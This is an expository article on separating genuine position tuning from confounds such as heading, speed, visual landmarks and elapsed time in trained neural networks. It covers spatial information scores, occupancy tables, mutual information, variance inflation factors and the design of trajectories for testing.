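# Separating position tuning from heading, speed, visual landmarks and elapsed time in trained neural networks

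## How a unit can show a place field without encoding position

A place field is a compact region of an environment in which one neuron, or one unit of an artificial neural network, is much more active than elsewhere. The term comes from recordings in rats. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, that fired almost only when the rat was in one small part of its surroundings. O'Keefe (2007), in *Hippocampal Neurophysiology in the Behaving Animal*, reviews later work on these "place cells". Artificial networks readily develop similar units. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports 307 place-like units in one trained network.

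A place field is weak evidence that a unit encodes position, because other variables always change along with position as an agent moves. In each part of a room, the agent tends to face certain ways, move at certain speeds, see certain things and arrive after a certain number of steps. A unit that responds to one of these variables and not to position will still be more active in some places than in others. Heading, speed, view and elapsed time are therefore confounds, meaning variables that vary with position along the recorded trajectories and could produce the place field by themselves.

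### Activity maps and occupancy

A unit is one element of a network layer, or of the hidden state that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. At every step, the experimenter records the unit's activation, which is a single number, and the agent's position. To make an activity map, the experimenter divides the floor into bins and averages the unit's activation over all the steps the agent spent in each bin. The number of steps spent in a bin is its occupancy.

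The original procedure uses spikes, and the network version uses activations. *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex* (2026), a study of aged mice, follows current practice by counting spikes and time on a 64-by-64 grid, smoothing both grids, and dividing spikes by time. Network studies do much the same. In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) plotted each unit's mean activity against the simulated animal's location. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), in which agents explore a branching maze, maps each unit's average activity over visits to each node, and also maps activity for the transitions between nodes. The transition maps are useful because an agent can enter a node from more than one side, and a unit that responds to one particular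 move into the node looks, on the node map, like a unit that responds to the node.

Dividing by occupancy corrects only for how long the agent stayed in a bin. If the agent faced north on nearly every visit, the bin's mean is almost entirely an average over north-facing steps.

### Spatial information

Researchers usually summarise a map with a single score, spatial information, measured in bits:

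I = Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ / r) log₂(rᵢ / r)

Here pᵢ is the share of all steps that the agent spent in bin i, rᵢ is the unit's mean activation in that bin, and r is its mean activation over all steps, which equals the sum of pᵢrᵢ. The formula comes from *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, in which Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues treated a neuron as a communication channel with the rat's location as input and spikes as output. In their example, a neuron fires at a constant rate on the left half of a platform and never on the right. If the rat spends half its time on each side, a spike conveys one bit about the rat's location. A neuron that fires only in one quarter conveys two bits per spike, and a little background firing elsewhere lowers the figure. A flat map scores zero. At the other extreme, *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields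 and preplay* notes that on a track of 50 equally visited bins, a neuron that fires in a single bin scores log₂ 50, about 5.6 bits.

Network research has adopted the score with little change. *REMI* (2025) uses it to measure how far a unit might count as a place cell, and *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) reports it in bits per time step. However, a network unit with graded activation has no spikes, so "bits per spike" no longer applies literally and the score becomes an index of how concentrated the map is. The logarithm also requires that no bin's mean be negative, but many units have activations on both sides of zero (those of Cueva and Wei range from −1 to 1). Adding a constant to the activation avoids the problem but alters the score, sometimes drastically.

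### A heading unit with a place field

In a hypothetical example, a unit has activation 1 whenever the agent faces north and 0 whenever it faces south. The agent spends 100 steps in each of two places, A and B, but it mostly faces north at A and south at B.

| Place | Steps facing north | Steps facing south | Occupancy | Summed activation | Activity map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
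| B | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

The map shows a unit nine times as active at A as at B. For the score, both values of pᵢ are 0.5 and the overall mean is 0.5, so the ratios rᵢ / r are 1.8 and 0.2. Place A contributes 0.5 × 1.8 × log₂ 1.8, or 0.76, and place B contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or −0.23. Spatial information is 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for two equally visited bins. Had the agent faced north on 50 steps in each place, both bins would read 0.5 and the score would be zero, with the unit itself unchanged; giving the two headings equal weight when averaging has the same effect on the map. (Adding 1 to every activation, incidentally, takes the score from 0.53 bits down to 0.05.)

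A significance test does not prevent this mistake. Skaggs and colleagues shifted each neuron's spikes in time relative to the rat's path, repeated this 100 times, and accepted a neuron as place-dependent if its real score was more than 2.29 standard deviations above the mean of the shifted scores. Given a long enough recording, the north-facing unit would pass easily, because shifting breaks the link between activation and heading as well as the link between activation and position. A high score therefore shows only that the map is not an accident of sampling.

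Position tuning can also look like heading tuning. Skaggs and colleagues applied the same formula, which works for any variable, to a real place cell. Heading alone accounted for 0.37 bits per spike, which looks like modest heading tuning. Location alone accounted for 1.82 bits, and location and heading together for 1.92. Heading therefore added only about 0.1 bits, which was within the error of the calculation, and they concluded that the cell had no detectable directionality. Most of the 0.37 bits presumably arose because the rat did not face all directions equally often inside the place field, though limited data can also inflate such scores.

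### Walls, speed, landmarks and step number

*Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* describes uneven sampling of headings as unavoidable in freely moving animals and often worst at the walls, where an animal can approach a location only from particular directions. Simulated agents have the same problem. Near a boundary, Cueva and Wei redrew the movement direction until the next step stayed inside the arena, which removes a range of headings from the bins along each wall. Many of their units were most active along one wall, which they suggest may be related to the asymmetry of movement there.

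Speed can produce a place field in the same way. Suppose a unit is active whenever the agent moves slowly, and the agent slows down before walls and at its goal. The unit will have a place field at the goal. Occupancy is also high there, but dividing by it does not remove the field, because the unit's activation is high at every step the agent spends there.

A visible landmark is the hardest confound to remove, because what an agent sees usually indicates where it is. If a unit responds to a poster that the agent can see only from one corner of a maze, the unit has a compact field in that corner. Morimoto, Fournier and Saleem (2025), in *A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice running through a virtual corridor. The neurons' peaks covered the whole corridor, as those of place cells might, but clustered around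 the landmarks. After a regression accounted for running speed and for what fell within each neuron's part of the visual field, position still improved the prediction for 76 of 367 neurons, or about a fifth. That share is a lower bound, and the true share could be up to about three times as high, because in matched simulations the method detected only about 31% of the neurons that truly had a position effect. Even in the 76 neurons, position accounted for only about 7% of the explainable response on average, and its effect did not always coincide with the neuron's peak. The location of a peak is therefore a poor guide to whether, or where, position contributes to a neuron's response.

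A unit that tracks elapsed time will show a place field whenever episodes begin at a fixed start and the agent follows a habitual route. If the unit's activation peaks at step 20, its place field will be wherever the agent usually is at that step. The agent in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* has something close to a built-in step counter, in which visual features trigger activity that passes along a sequence of units. Units further along the sequence had broader place fields, as one would expect if they mark the time since a visual event, because the agent could have reached more places after a longer delay.

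### Position tuning as invariance

A unit is tuned to position if its activation still depends on position when heading, speed, view and elapsed time vary. This definition has to leave open how the response arises, because position is a relation between an agent and a room, and a network that isn't given coordinates can get it only from images, movement signals and memory. Cueva and Wei's network received only speed and direction and had to accumulate them over time. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, place-like units still appear without explicit motion input, apparently because consecutive observations along a path contain enough information about movement.

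In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) trained a network with no memory on images from a virtual rat's viewpoint, using a learning rule that favours outputs that change slowly. Every response in such a network is a function of the current image, so the units can't be divided into those that respond to position and those that respond "only" to the view. They can be compared by what their responses are invariant to, which depended on how the rat moved. When the rat turned quickly relative to its running speed, the network developed units with single place fields that were the same whichever way the rat faced. When it turned slowly, the same architecture in the same room developed units selective for heading and invariant to position. When the rat kept its gaze on one spot of the wall while moving, the units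 responded to the spot it was looking at, wherever the rat stood. The results held with a field of view as narrow as 60°, so the invariance to heading did not depend on the 320° view the rat was originally given.

In animals, invariance to heading is strong evidence that a place field is not a response to a single scene. A neuron that responded to one scene in front of the rat would fire very differently as the rat turned, so O'Keefe takes the non-directional fields that rats show in open arenas to rule out that explanation.

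A place field seems to be weak evidence that a unit encodes position when nobody has tested the field's invariance. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* found units that met criteria for place cells in networks built for object recognition, including networks with random, untrained weights, and proposed these networks as a null hypothesis for claims about spatial cells. A reviewer objected that few of the units had place fields independent of heading, unlike in the hippocampus, and that the existence of a control proves little until someone shows that the real data do no better. Both points are fair, and they suggest using the number of heading-independent fields in an untrained copy of a network, run on the same trajectories, as the baseline for the trained network.

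Invariance is also relative to the changes that someone has tested. Skaggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35% of hippocampal cells fired selectively by place on a maze with the lights on, and 20% with the lights off. A network that has no memory and receives only images would have no information about its position in the dark. Researchers who claim position tuning should therefore report which variables they varied and over what range.

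### False, modulated and conjunctive fields

When a researcher varies the confounds, a place field can turn out to be false, real but modulated by another variable, or conjunctive, meaning that the unit responds only to a combination such as one place and one heading. The next table, also an illustration, gives three units' activation for each place and heading, and the maps that result from the skewed headings above and from balanced ones.

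| Unit | A, north | A, south | B, north | B, south | Skewed map (A / B) | Balanced map (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False field | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Modulated field | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 / 0 | 0.75 / 0 |
| Conjunctive response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |

On the skewed trajectories, the three units' maps are nearly alike. Balancing the headings flattens the false field, but the other two units each keep a field at A and one bit of spatial information. Distinguishing those two requires separate values for north and south.

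Modulated place fields are common in the brain, so a dependence on speed or heading does not by itself mean that a place field is spurious. In *Activities of visual cortical and hippocampal neurons co-fluctuate in freely moving rats*, running speed correlated from lap to lap with firing rate changes in 619 of 1,510 place cells (41%) and with shifts in the field's centre in 25%. Chance alone would give about 5% at the significance level used.

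Conjunctive responses depend heavily on the routes an animal takes. On narrow tracks, most place cells fire in only one direction of travel, and O'Keefe says such a cell might be better described as representing "a serial position along a path". He cites an experiment in which Markus and colleagues let rats forage at random in a cylinder, then retrained them to run directly between four reward sites there. The share of directional fields rose from about 20% to 40%. Routes during training can shape a network's units in a similar way. Franzius and colleagues simulated a linear track on which the virtual rat rarely turned round midway, and found that six of ten units were active only when the rat was at a particular place and facing a particular direction.

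## Checking how closely position is tied to other variables in the recorded trajectories

The north-facing unit's false place field came from a skew in its agent's headings. Such a skew is in the trajectories, not the activations, so an experimenter can find it before scoring any unit, and one set of checks covers the whole network.

### What to log at each step

Researchers can't rule out a variable they didn't record. Recording is easy in a simulation, so it is worth logging more variables than the first analysis needs.

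ForageWorld, a simulated foraging task, is a good case because its logs are unusually full, with the agent's complete hidden state and some thirty other variables. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive by finding food and water, sleeping and avoiding predators on a 96-by-96 grid with a new layout each episode. The agent has a recurrent layer of 512 units and sees a 9-by-11 window of cells around itself.

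| Variable | Why it can mimic position | In ForageWorld's log |
|---|---|---|
| Position | (needed for every map) | Yes, from the arena's corner and from the start |
| Heading | Agents face certain ways in certain places | No entry |
| Movement direction | Differs from heading when an agent moves sideways or backwards | Follows from successive positions |
| Speed or last action | Agents slow down at walls and goals | Action |
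| Turning | Agents turn at corners and junctions | Follows from changes in movement direction |
| Collisions | Occur only at walls and obstacles | Suggested by a move that leaves position unchanged |
| Image or its embedding | The view usually indicates the place | No entry |
| Step number | Routes repeat from a fixed start | Follows from the order of steps in an episode |
| Distance travelled | As for step number, but stops when the agent stops | Follows from successive positions |
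| Reward and goal distance | Goals have locations | Reward follows from health, food, drink and energy; distance to the nearest food animal |

Most of the missing variables are easy to recompute, but the image is not. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact locations of all trees, rocks and lakes, which limited their study of landmarks. Testing whether a ForageWorld unit responds to a place or to a nearby lake would require saving the images too. If the images take up too much space, the output of the network's first layer is a sensible substitute, since the recurrent units receive it.

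Goal distance is easy to overlook. In *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, the animals spent most of each session near the goal zone. Random starting points do not remove the problem. The agent in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* began each episode at a random location at least 5 units from the goal, which weakens the correlation between position and steps since the start. But successful episodes ended at the goal, so the number of remaining steps would tend to fall as the agent approached it.

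### The joint occupancy table

The simplest check is a table of counts, where the entry n(i, k) is the number of steps the agent spent in position bin i while another variable, such as heading, had value k. Each row sums to the bin's occupancy. The illustration below extends the earlier example of two places and two headings to four sets of trajectories and includes the two measures explained in the next sections.

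| Trajectories | A, north | A, south | B, north | B, south | Mutual information (bits) | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Skewed | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.53 | 2.8 |
| Nearly tied | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0.92 | 25 |
| Tied | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | infinite |

The empty cells matter most. If the agent never faced south at A, the recording contains no evidence about how a unit would respond to that combination, and any regression estimate for it is extrapolated from other places. A longer recording will fill the cells that are empty by chance, but not those that are empty because the agent's habits or the room's layout exclude the combination.

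Table cells with little data are nearly as bad as empty ones. *Behavioral decomposition reveals rich encoding structure employed across neocortex in rats* keeps only bins in which the animal spent at least 400 milliseconds. For a network, requiring a minimum number of separate episodes makes more sense, because fifty consecutive steps in one corner amount to a single visit. Tables that each pair position with one variable can also look full when a combination of three is missing. For example, the agent might face south at A only when it is moving slowly. With 400 position bins, eight headings and five speeds, there are 16,000 such combinations, so examining them is practical only in the parts of the room where a unit has its field.

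### Mutual information

Mutual information reduces the table to one number, in bits: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Neuroscientists often apply it to a stimulus and a response, as *Movement and VIP Interneuron Activation Differentially Modulate Encoding in Mouse Auditory Cortex* does for sounds and spike counts. For position and another variable it is

I(position; k) = Σᵢ Σₖ p(i, k) log₂ [p(i, k) / (p(i) p(k))]

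where p(i, k) is n(i, k) divided by the total number of steps, and p(i) and p(k) are the shares of steps in bin i and with value k. If the agent faces every way equally often in every place, the ratio is 1 in every cell and the sum is zero.

On the skewed trajectories, mutual information is 0.53 bits, which is also the spatial information of the north-facing unit. The two agree for a reason. For a unit that is active at one heading k and silent at all others, the formula for spatial information reduces to

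Σᵢ p(i | k) log₂ [p(i | k) / p(i)]

where p(i | k) is the share of the steps with heading k that fell in bin i. This is the amount by which that heading narrows down the agent's position, and mutual information is its average over all headings, weighted by how often each occurs. A unit that responds to several headings mixes their distributions over the room, and mixing cannot push the score above the highest value for any single heading. The trajectories alone therefore set a ceiling on the spatial information of any unit with non-negative activation that depends only on heading, leaving aside noise and variation within a heading bin. If a unit scores well above the ceiling, something besides heading is contributing, though it need not be position.

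Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. If two variables are unrelated, the expected estimate is roughly (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where a and b are the numbers of bins and N is the number of independent samples. With 400 position bins, eight headings and 10,000 independent samples, this is 0.20 bits, so a raw value of 0.2 bits would not indicate that position and heading are related. Steps in a trajectory are not independent, so the inflation is larger for the same number of samples.

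### The variance inflation factor

A table of position against one variable can miss a tie that involves several variables at once. The variance inflation factor (VIF) covers that case, and it measures how far the overlap will hamper a regression. The experimenter predicts one variable from all the others with a linear regression, notes the share of its variance that the prediction accounts for, R², and computes

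VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

If the other variables do not predict position at all, the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1. If they predict it with an R² of 0.9, the VIF is 10, and with an R² of 0.99 it is 100.

The name comes from the formula for the uncertainty of a regression coefficient. As O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, sets out, the variance of the coefficient for variable i is

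σ² / [(1 − Rᵢ²) Σxᵢ²]

where σ² is the variance that the full regression leaves unexplained and Σxᵢ² is the sum of the variable's squared deviations from its mean. A VIF of 10 thus multiplies the coefficient's variance by 10 and its standard error by about 3.2. Only the part of a variable that the others do not predict helps to estimate its effect.

Many researchers treat a VIF of 10 as the highest acceptable value. O'Brien argues against any such limit, because a large sample or a high proportion of variance explained can offset a high VIF. In one of his examples, a regression with 100 cases, a VIF of 1.25 and 40% of the variance explained gives a coefficient three times its standard error. A second regression has a VIF of 20, but with 397 cases and 90% of the variance explained, its coefficient is 3.67 times its standard error.

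*The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that a VIF below some threshold does not make significant results among correlated variables more credible. The VIF also measures only linear relations, so it can miss strong dependencies in navigation data. Suppose an agent roams evenly around the centre of a square room. Its distance from the centre is an exact function of its coordinates x and y, but a linear regression on x and y predicts none of it, and the VIF is 1. Entering position as a set of bins, with one indicator variable per bin, largely avoids this problem. Because headings of 359° and 1° are almost the same direction, heading is usually replaced by its sine and cosine.

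### Why steps are not independent samples

All three measures become more reliable with more data, but a trajectory contains far fewer independent samples than steps. An agent at step 500 is close to where it was at step 499, and a recurrent network carries over most of its hidden state between steps. Two series that both change slowly will often rise and fall together by chance. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration from 2021 in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

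The same error has affected published research. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* examines neurons that seem to encode how valuable an animal considers an action, which changes slowly as the animal learns. The standard regression test assumed that trials were independent, so it also classified simulated neurons as encoding action value when their firing was a random walk unrelated to the task. The more the simulated firing drifted, the more of these neurons the test misclassified.

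The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number. *Assessing time series correlation significance* describes it as the number of independent observations that would give the same statistics. For two unrelated series in which each value depends only on the one before it plus noise, *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives a formula that dates back to 1935:

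N_eff = N (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here a and b are the correlations between successive values in each series. If a unit's activation and the agent's x coordinate both have a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next, then 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The formula is more useful as a warning than as a correction, because real trajectories have longer-range structure that is difficult to estimate from one smooth series.

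Whole episodes are a safer unit of replication. If the simulator resets the hidden state and the agent's location between episodes, one episode has no direct influence on the next. Confidence intervals should then come from resampling episodes, and tests of prediction should hold out entire episodes. For claims about a type of network rather than one trained copy, the sample size is the number of networks trained. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead split each episode, training their position decoders on the first 75% and testing them on the last 25%. This keeps most test steps well away from training steps, but both parts of an episode share an arena, and all the test steps come late in the episode. They also varied the number of arenas to check that the decoder did not rely on the features of one.

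The Transmitter describes a significance test called session permutation, which compares neural activity with behaviour from other recording sessions. The network version pairs each episode's activations with the positions from another episode and recomputes the score many times. Both series keep their slow drift, so if the real score stands out from the recomputed ones, drift does not explain it. The test needs at least four episodes to get below the usual 5% level, because four episodes can be paired in 24 ways and three in only six.

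Like the time-shift test of Skaggs and colleagues, this test does not remove confounds, but it is useful when routes repeat. If the agent takes nearly the same path in every episode, positions from another episode fit a unit's activations almost as well as those from the same episode, so the unit's real score will be little higher than its score with swapped positions. A unit that only counts steps along a habitual route would therefore fail the test, although a true place unit would also fail on those trajectories.

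### Elapsed time and collinearity in ForageWorld

Every ForageWorld episode begins at the centre of the arena, and an agent that moves at most one cell per step needs about 48 steps to reach an edge. A joint table of step number and distance from the start must therefore have no data for long distances at early steps.

After that, how closely position is tied to elapsed time depends on what the agent does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that agents explored in loops that gradually expanded to cover most of the arena, so they tend to reach distant places later. The tie is loose, however, because the loops return to the origin and agents then enter a phase in which they mostly move directly between known food patches. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes both patterns. Bins near the centre would therefore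 collect steps from all parts of an episode, and bins near the edge mainly later ones. A unit whose activation grew only with time would have a map that was low near the centre and high around the edge. Episodes can run for thousands of steps, so a single figure for a whole episode could hide a strong tie during exploration. It is better to compute the measures separately for early and late steps.

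Simmons-Edler and colleagues checked for collinearity, but in a different analysis. They used a generalised linear model (GLM), a regression that passes a weighted sum of variables through a fixed function, to predict which food patch an agent would revisit. The seven variables described each patch's history, including how recently the agent had visited it, how many food animals it had seen there and how large its errors in predicting its own position had been. Every VIF was below 10. However, the check covered predictors of patch choice rather than unit activity, so it doesn't show that position varies independently of step number, heading or view. Such evidence would matter for the GLMs mentioned in the 2026 account, which predict single units' activity from position bins.

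The patch-choice model treats 7,978 decisions by five agents as independent, apart from a separate baseline for each agent. If episodes were counted as the independent samples instead, the effect of recency would probably remain significant, since it is about 21 times its standard error, but the effect of time spent at a patch (p = 0.032) might not.

### When to collect new data

If two variables overlap only partly, a regression can separate them, given enough episodes. With too few, the confidence intervals are wide, and the coefficients change size, or even sign, when the experimenter refits the model to different episodes. O'Brien lists another symptom, which is that the model as a whole predicts well but no single variable in it is significant. More data of the same kind will help unless the overlap is perfect, but it will help slowly if the variables rarely differ. In the nearly tied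 trajectories above, only two steps out of 200 distinguish the variables, so if both steps come from one episode, the result depends on that episode.

If two variables always vary together, recording more of the same behaviour won't separate them, and the experimenter has to change the trajectories or the inputs. Signs of this problem are cells that stay empty as episodes accumulate and a VIF that is infinite or keeps climbing. An ordinary regression may then fail to return a unique solution. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, is more misleading because it always returns an answer. Given two identical variables, it divides the weight equally between them, so both appear to contribute.

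ForageWorld logs the agent's position relative to both the corner of the arena and the starting point. Every episode starts at the centre, so the two measurements differ only by a constant, and no analysis of these episodes can tell whether a unit encodes location in the arena or displacement from the start. Separating the two would require episodes that start in other places.

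## Designing trajectories and inputs that break the correlations

Starting some ForageWorld episodes away from the centre would break one correlation, but it would also put the agent in a situation it never encountered in training. Most ways of breaking a correlation involve this trade-off. Controlling the agent's path more tightly lets the experimenter separate more variables, but it may also take the network further from the conditions in which it learned.

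### Every position at every heading

Control is easiest when the network has no memory, because its activation then depends only on the current input and the experimenter doesn't need a trajectory. The experimenter can place the agent at every position, turn it to every heading and record each unit's response, so every cell of the joint occupancy table has the same count. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* tested object-recognition networks on a grid of 17 by 17 positions with 24 headings, which needs 6,936 images.

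Full crossing is common for networks without memory. *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis* (2011) trained on 50,000 steps of a random walk but tested on a separate, regular grid of positions and orientations. In *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026) used 25 by 25 positions and six headings to test an agent that had learned to find an unmarked goal.

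A map averaged evenly over headings hides any dependence on heading, so it helps to keep the maps for single headings too. In *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (2018), the main maps average each unit's activity over 16 headings, and another set shows how one unit's map changes as the agent turns. That unit's field stayed largely the same, although the agent saw only 90° of the room at a time. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (2025) computes the centre of a unit's field separately for each heading, which reveals fields that move when the agent turns.

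Franzius and colleagues summarized each unit's responses with two numbers. Positional variance is the variance of activation across positions at a fixed heading, averaged over headings. Directional variance is the variance across headings at a fixed position, averaged over positions. The values below are for the three hypothetical units introduced earlier, with two places and two headings.

| Unit | Positional variance | Directional variance |
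|---|---|---|
| False field | 0 | 0.25 |
| Modulated field | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Conjunctive response | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A perfect place unit would have no directional variance. Both numbers depend on the scale of the unit's activation, so the useful comparison is between the two numbers for one unit.

Full crossing can't separate position from variables that position and heading completely determine. In an unchanging room, the view is one such variable. For Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agent, another is the goal vector, a second input that gives the agent's heading and the distance and direction to the goal. Because the goal never moved, no placement of the agent could separate this vector from position.

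Vijayabaskaran and Cheng rotated the goal vector in the agent's input. When they also removed the images, the centres of the place fields rotated around the goal by almost exactly the same angle. When the agent had images as well, many fields rotated much less and some stayed where they were. Without images, the fields therefore depended on the vector and not on the room, which activity maps from normal inputs could not have shown.

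### Paths for networks with memory

A recurrent network's activation also depends on what came before, so presenting the same images in random order would not work, because each image would follow an impossible jump. *Time Makes Space* (2024) attributes the place fields in its networks to an agent's continuous experience as it moves, and predicts that a rapidly changing sensory context will disrupt them. The experimenter therefore has to pair each position with the different ways of reaching it.

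A script for one visit specifies a place, a direction of approach, a speed and the step number on arrival. The script is easiest to build backwards from the arrival. The experimenter sets a straight final approach to the place at the chosen direction and speed, picks a random starting point, and joins the two with a wandering path long enough to arrive at the specified step. The wandering part should differ between visits, or the script will only replace one fixed route with another.

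If the agent can look one way and move another, heading and movement direction should vary separately. In Cueva and Wei's simulations the agent always faces the way it moves, so no path could distinguish the two. Varying the speed also separates elapsed time from distance travelled.

The number of paths grows quickly. For example, combining 100 places, eight directions of approach, three speeds and three arrival times (steps 50, 100 and 200) takes 7,200 visits and 840,000 steps, before any repeats. A single path can provide several of these visits, since an agent on its way to one place passes through others.

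Random starts break the link between position and step number, but at first the network may not have an accurate estimate of its position. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016) started each trial of one task at a random location that the network had to infer from its movements and contacts with the walls. The network's localisation error fell sharply only after about five contacts. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) also has no position information in its first steps and improves as it explores. Including those steps in an activity map would blur a real place field. It is better to plot localisation error against step number, discard the steps before the error levels off, and vary arrival times only after that point.

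The length of the training trajectories also limits how long a script should be. The path-integration module in *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (2025) learned from trajectories of 20 steps, so a script with a visit at step 200 would be at least ten times as long as those. According to *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, earlier recurrent models typically trained on segments of 20 to 40 steps and moved the agent to a new position after each one. The network in that paper carries its hidden state from one segment to the next, which keeps its experience continuous.

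### Scripted, replayed, random and free paths

Scripts are not the only option, and each alternative keeps the agent closer to some kind of ordinary behaviour.

| Paths | What they separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Position from heading, speed and step number, by design | Many paths; the network may enter states it never met in training |
| Replayed | The network's responses from its choice of path; also one variable at a time, if the experimenter edits the path | Unedited paths keep their original correlations |
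| Random walk | Position from goals and habitual routes | Heading and speed still depend on position near walls |
| Free behaviour | Only what the agent happens to vary | Many combinations stay empty |

In a replay, the experimenter records a path and then moves an agent along it again, regardless of what the network would have chosen to do. Several networks, including an untrained copy, can then receive identical inputs. The experimenter can also make small edits to the replay for controlled comparisons. If the agent retraces the path in the opposite direction, it passes through the same places facing the other way. At half speed, it passes through them with the same headings but at later steps. If a network receives its own last action as an input, the experimenter has to supply the replayed action instead, because the action input would otherwise not match the movement in the network's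 view.

Random walks are usually biased. In *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation*, the simulated rodent slows down when it approaches a wall and turns away from it, so its speed and heading depend on position near walls. The agent in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* turns gradually until it runs along the wall, which over-represents the two headings parallel to the wall. Random walks therefore need the same joint occupancy tables as any other trajectories. An experimenter can exclude the outermost bins from the analysis or, if the simulator allows, let the agent's heading vary independently of its movement.

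Free behaviour separates the variables least, but it is the only one of the four that shows what units do when the agent performs its task. For a network that doesn't choose its own actions, the equivalent is a new set of paths from the process that generated its training data.

### When a test goes beyond the training

The main risk with scripted paths is that they may put the network in states that never occurred in training. If a unit's place field disappears on a scripted path, the field may have been a product of heading or elapsed time. Alternatively, the unit may have been tuned to position, and the field may have disappeared because the network no longer tracks position accurately.

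Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's experiments show how much the range of conditions covered in training can matter. They trained some agents with images and a goal vector always present, and others with one of the two missing for a third of the training time. They then tested both groups with one input removed. In the first group, almost all the place units lost their original fields, and the agents navigated much worse. In the second group, many units kept their fields in the same location, especially when only the goal vector remained. Both groups had the same architecture and took the same test, so the difference came from their training.

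Two checks can show whether scripted paths push the network too far from how it operates on natural paths. The first compares its performance on the two kinds of path, such as its error in predicting its location or its next observation. The second measures the distance from each hidden state on a scripted path to the nearest hidden state recorded on natural paths, using the distance between natural states in different episodes as a baseline. If the scripted states are much further away than this baseline, a missing place field is weak evidence that a unit isn't tuned to position.

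Researchers should report each unit's activity maps from natural and scripted paths separately. A field that appears in the same place on both is good evidence that the variables the script controls did not produce it. A field that appears only on natural paths probably does not reflect position tuning if the network still performs well on the scripted paths. If the network performs poorly on them, the result is inconclusive. A field that appears only on scripted paths may reflect a combination of variables that the agent rarely produces by itself, or merely an unfamiliar state.

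Natural paths can also give misleading results. Franzius and colleagues found that when training data were scarce and the training paths seldom crossed, their network's outputs were as intended on the training path but not on other paths. Maps from the training path alone would not have revealed this.

A compromise between free and scripted paths is to let the agent behave freely, save the state of the simulator and the network, and script only the next few steps, once for each direction of approach. Each test then starts from a state that the network reached by itself. But a short script cannot change the agent's earlier history, so this method is better at separating position from heading or speed than from elapsed time.

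### Measuring the same units on different trajectories

In an early control of this kind, Kanitscheider and Fiete trained networks of 256 recurrent units to track a simulated rat as it moved at random through polygonal rooms. Each network received noisy signals about the rat's speed and direction, and about the distance and angle of a wall when the rat touched one, but no images.

In a network that had learned 100 rooms, four typical units were each mapped twice in the same room, using different trajectories. Each unit's fields were in the same places on both maps, but changed when the rat was in another room. The same was true of a second network in rooms it had never encountered. Across all the units, hidden states were also more alike between trials in the same room than between trials in different rooms.

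Agreement between two sets of trajectories shows that a map is not an artifact of particular routes, but it does not rule out a confound present in both sets. Kanitscheider and Fiete's two sets were both random, so both presumably contained any correlation between heading and position near the walls. The network that had learned 100 rooms also started every trial at the same point, which correlates position with elapsed time for at least the first steps. The control would be stronger if the two sets differed by design, for example with clockwise loops in one and anticlockwise in the other.

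In their network, all the units received heading information, and the network used it to work out location, yet a representative sample of 20 units had little or no heading tuning. A network can evidently use a variable without its units being tuned to it. The result also makes it less likely that heading produced the place fields. However, a heading curve averages over the whole room, so a unit that responds most to north in one corner and south in another would have a flat curve. Ruling this out requires separate maps for each heading.

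### How movement during training shapes the units

A balanced test measures what a network has learned, and what it learns depends on how the agent moved during training. The clearest demonstration is the network of Franzius and colleagues, with its preference for slowly changing outputs. The learning rule, slow feature analysis, takes an input x(t) and an output y(t) = g(x(t)) and minimises

Δ(y) = ⟨(dy/dt)²⟩

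where the brackets denote an average over time. Each output must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, which rules out a constant, and must not correlate with the others. It must also depend on the current input alone. The network therefore can't achieve slowness by averaging over the past, and has to find something in each image that itself changes slowly.

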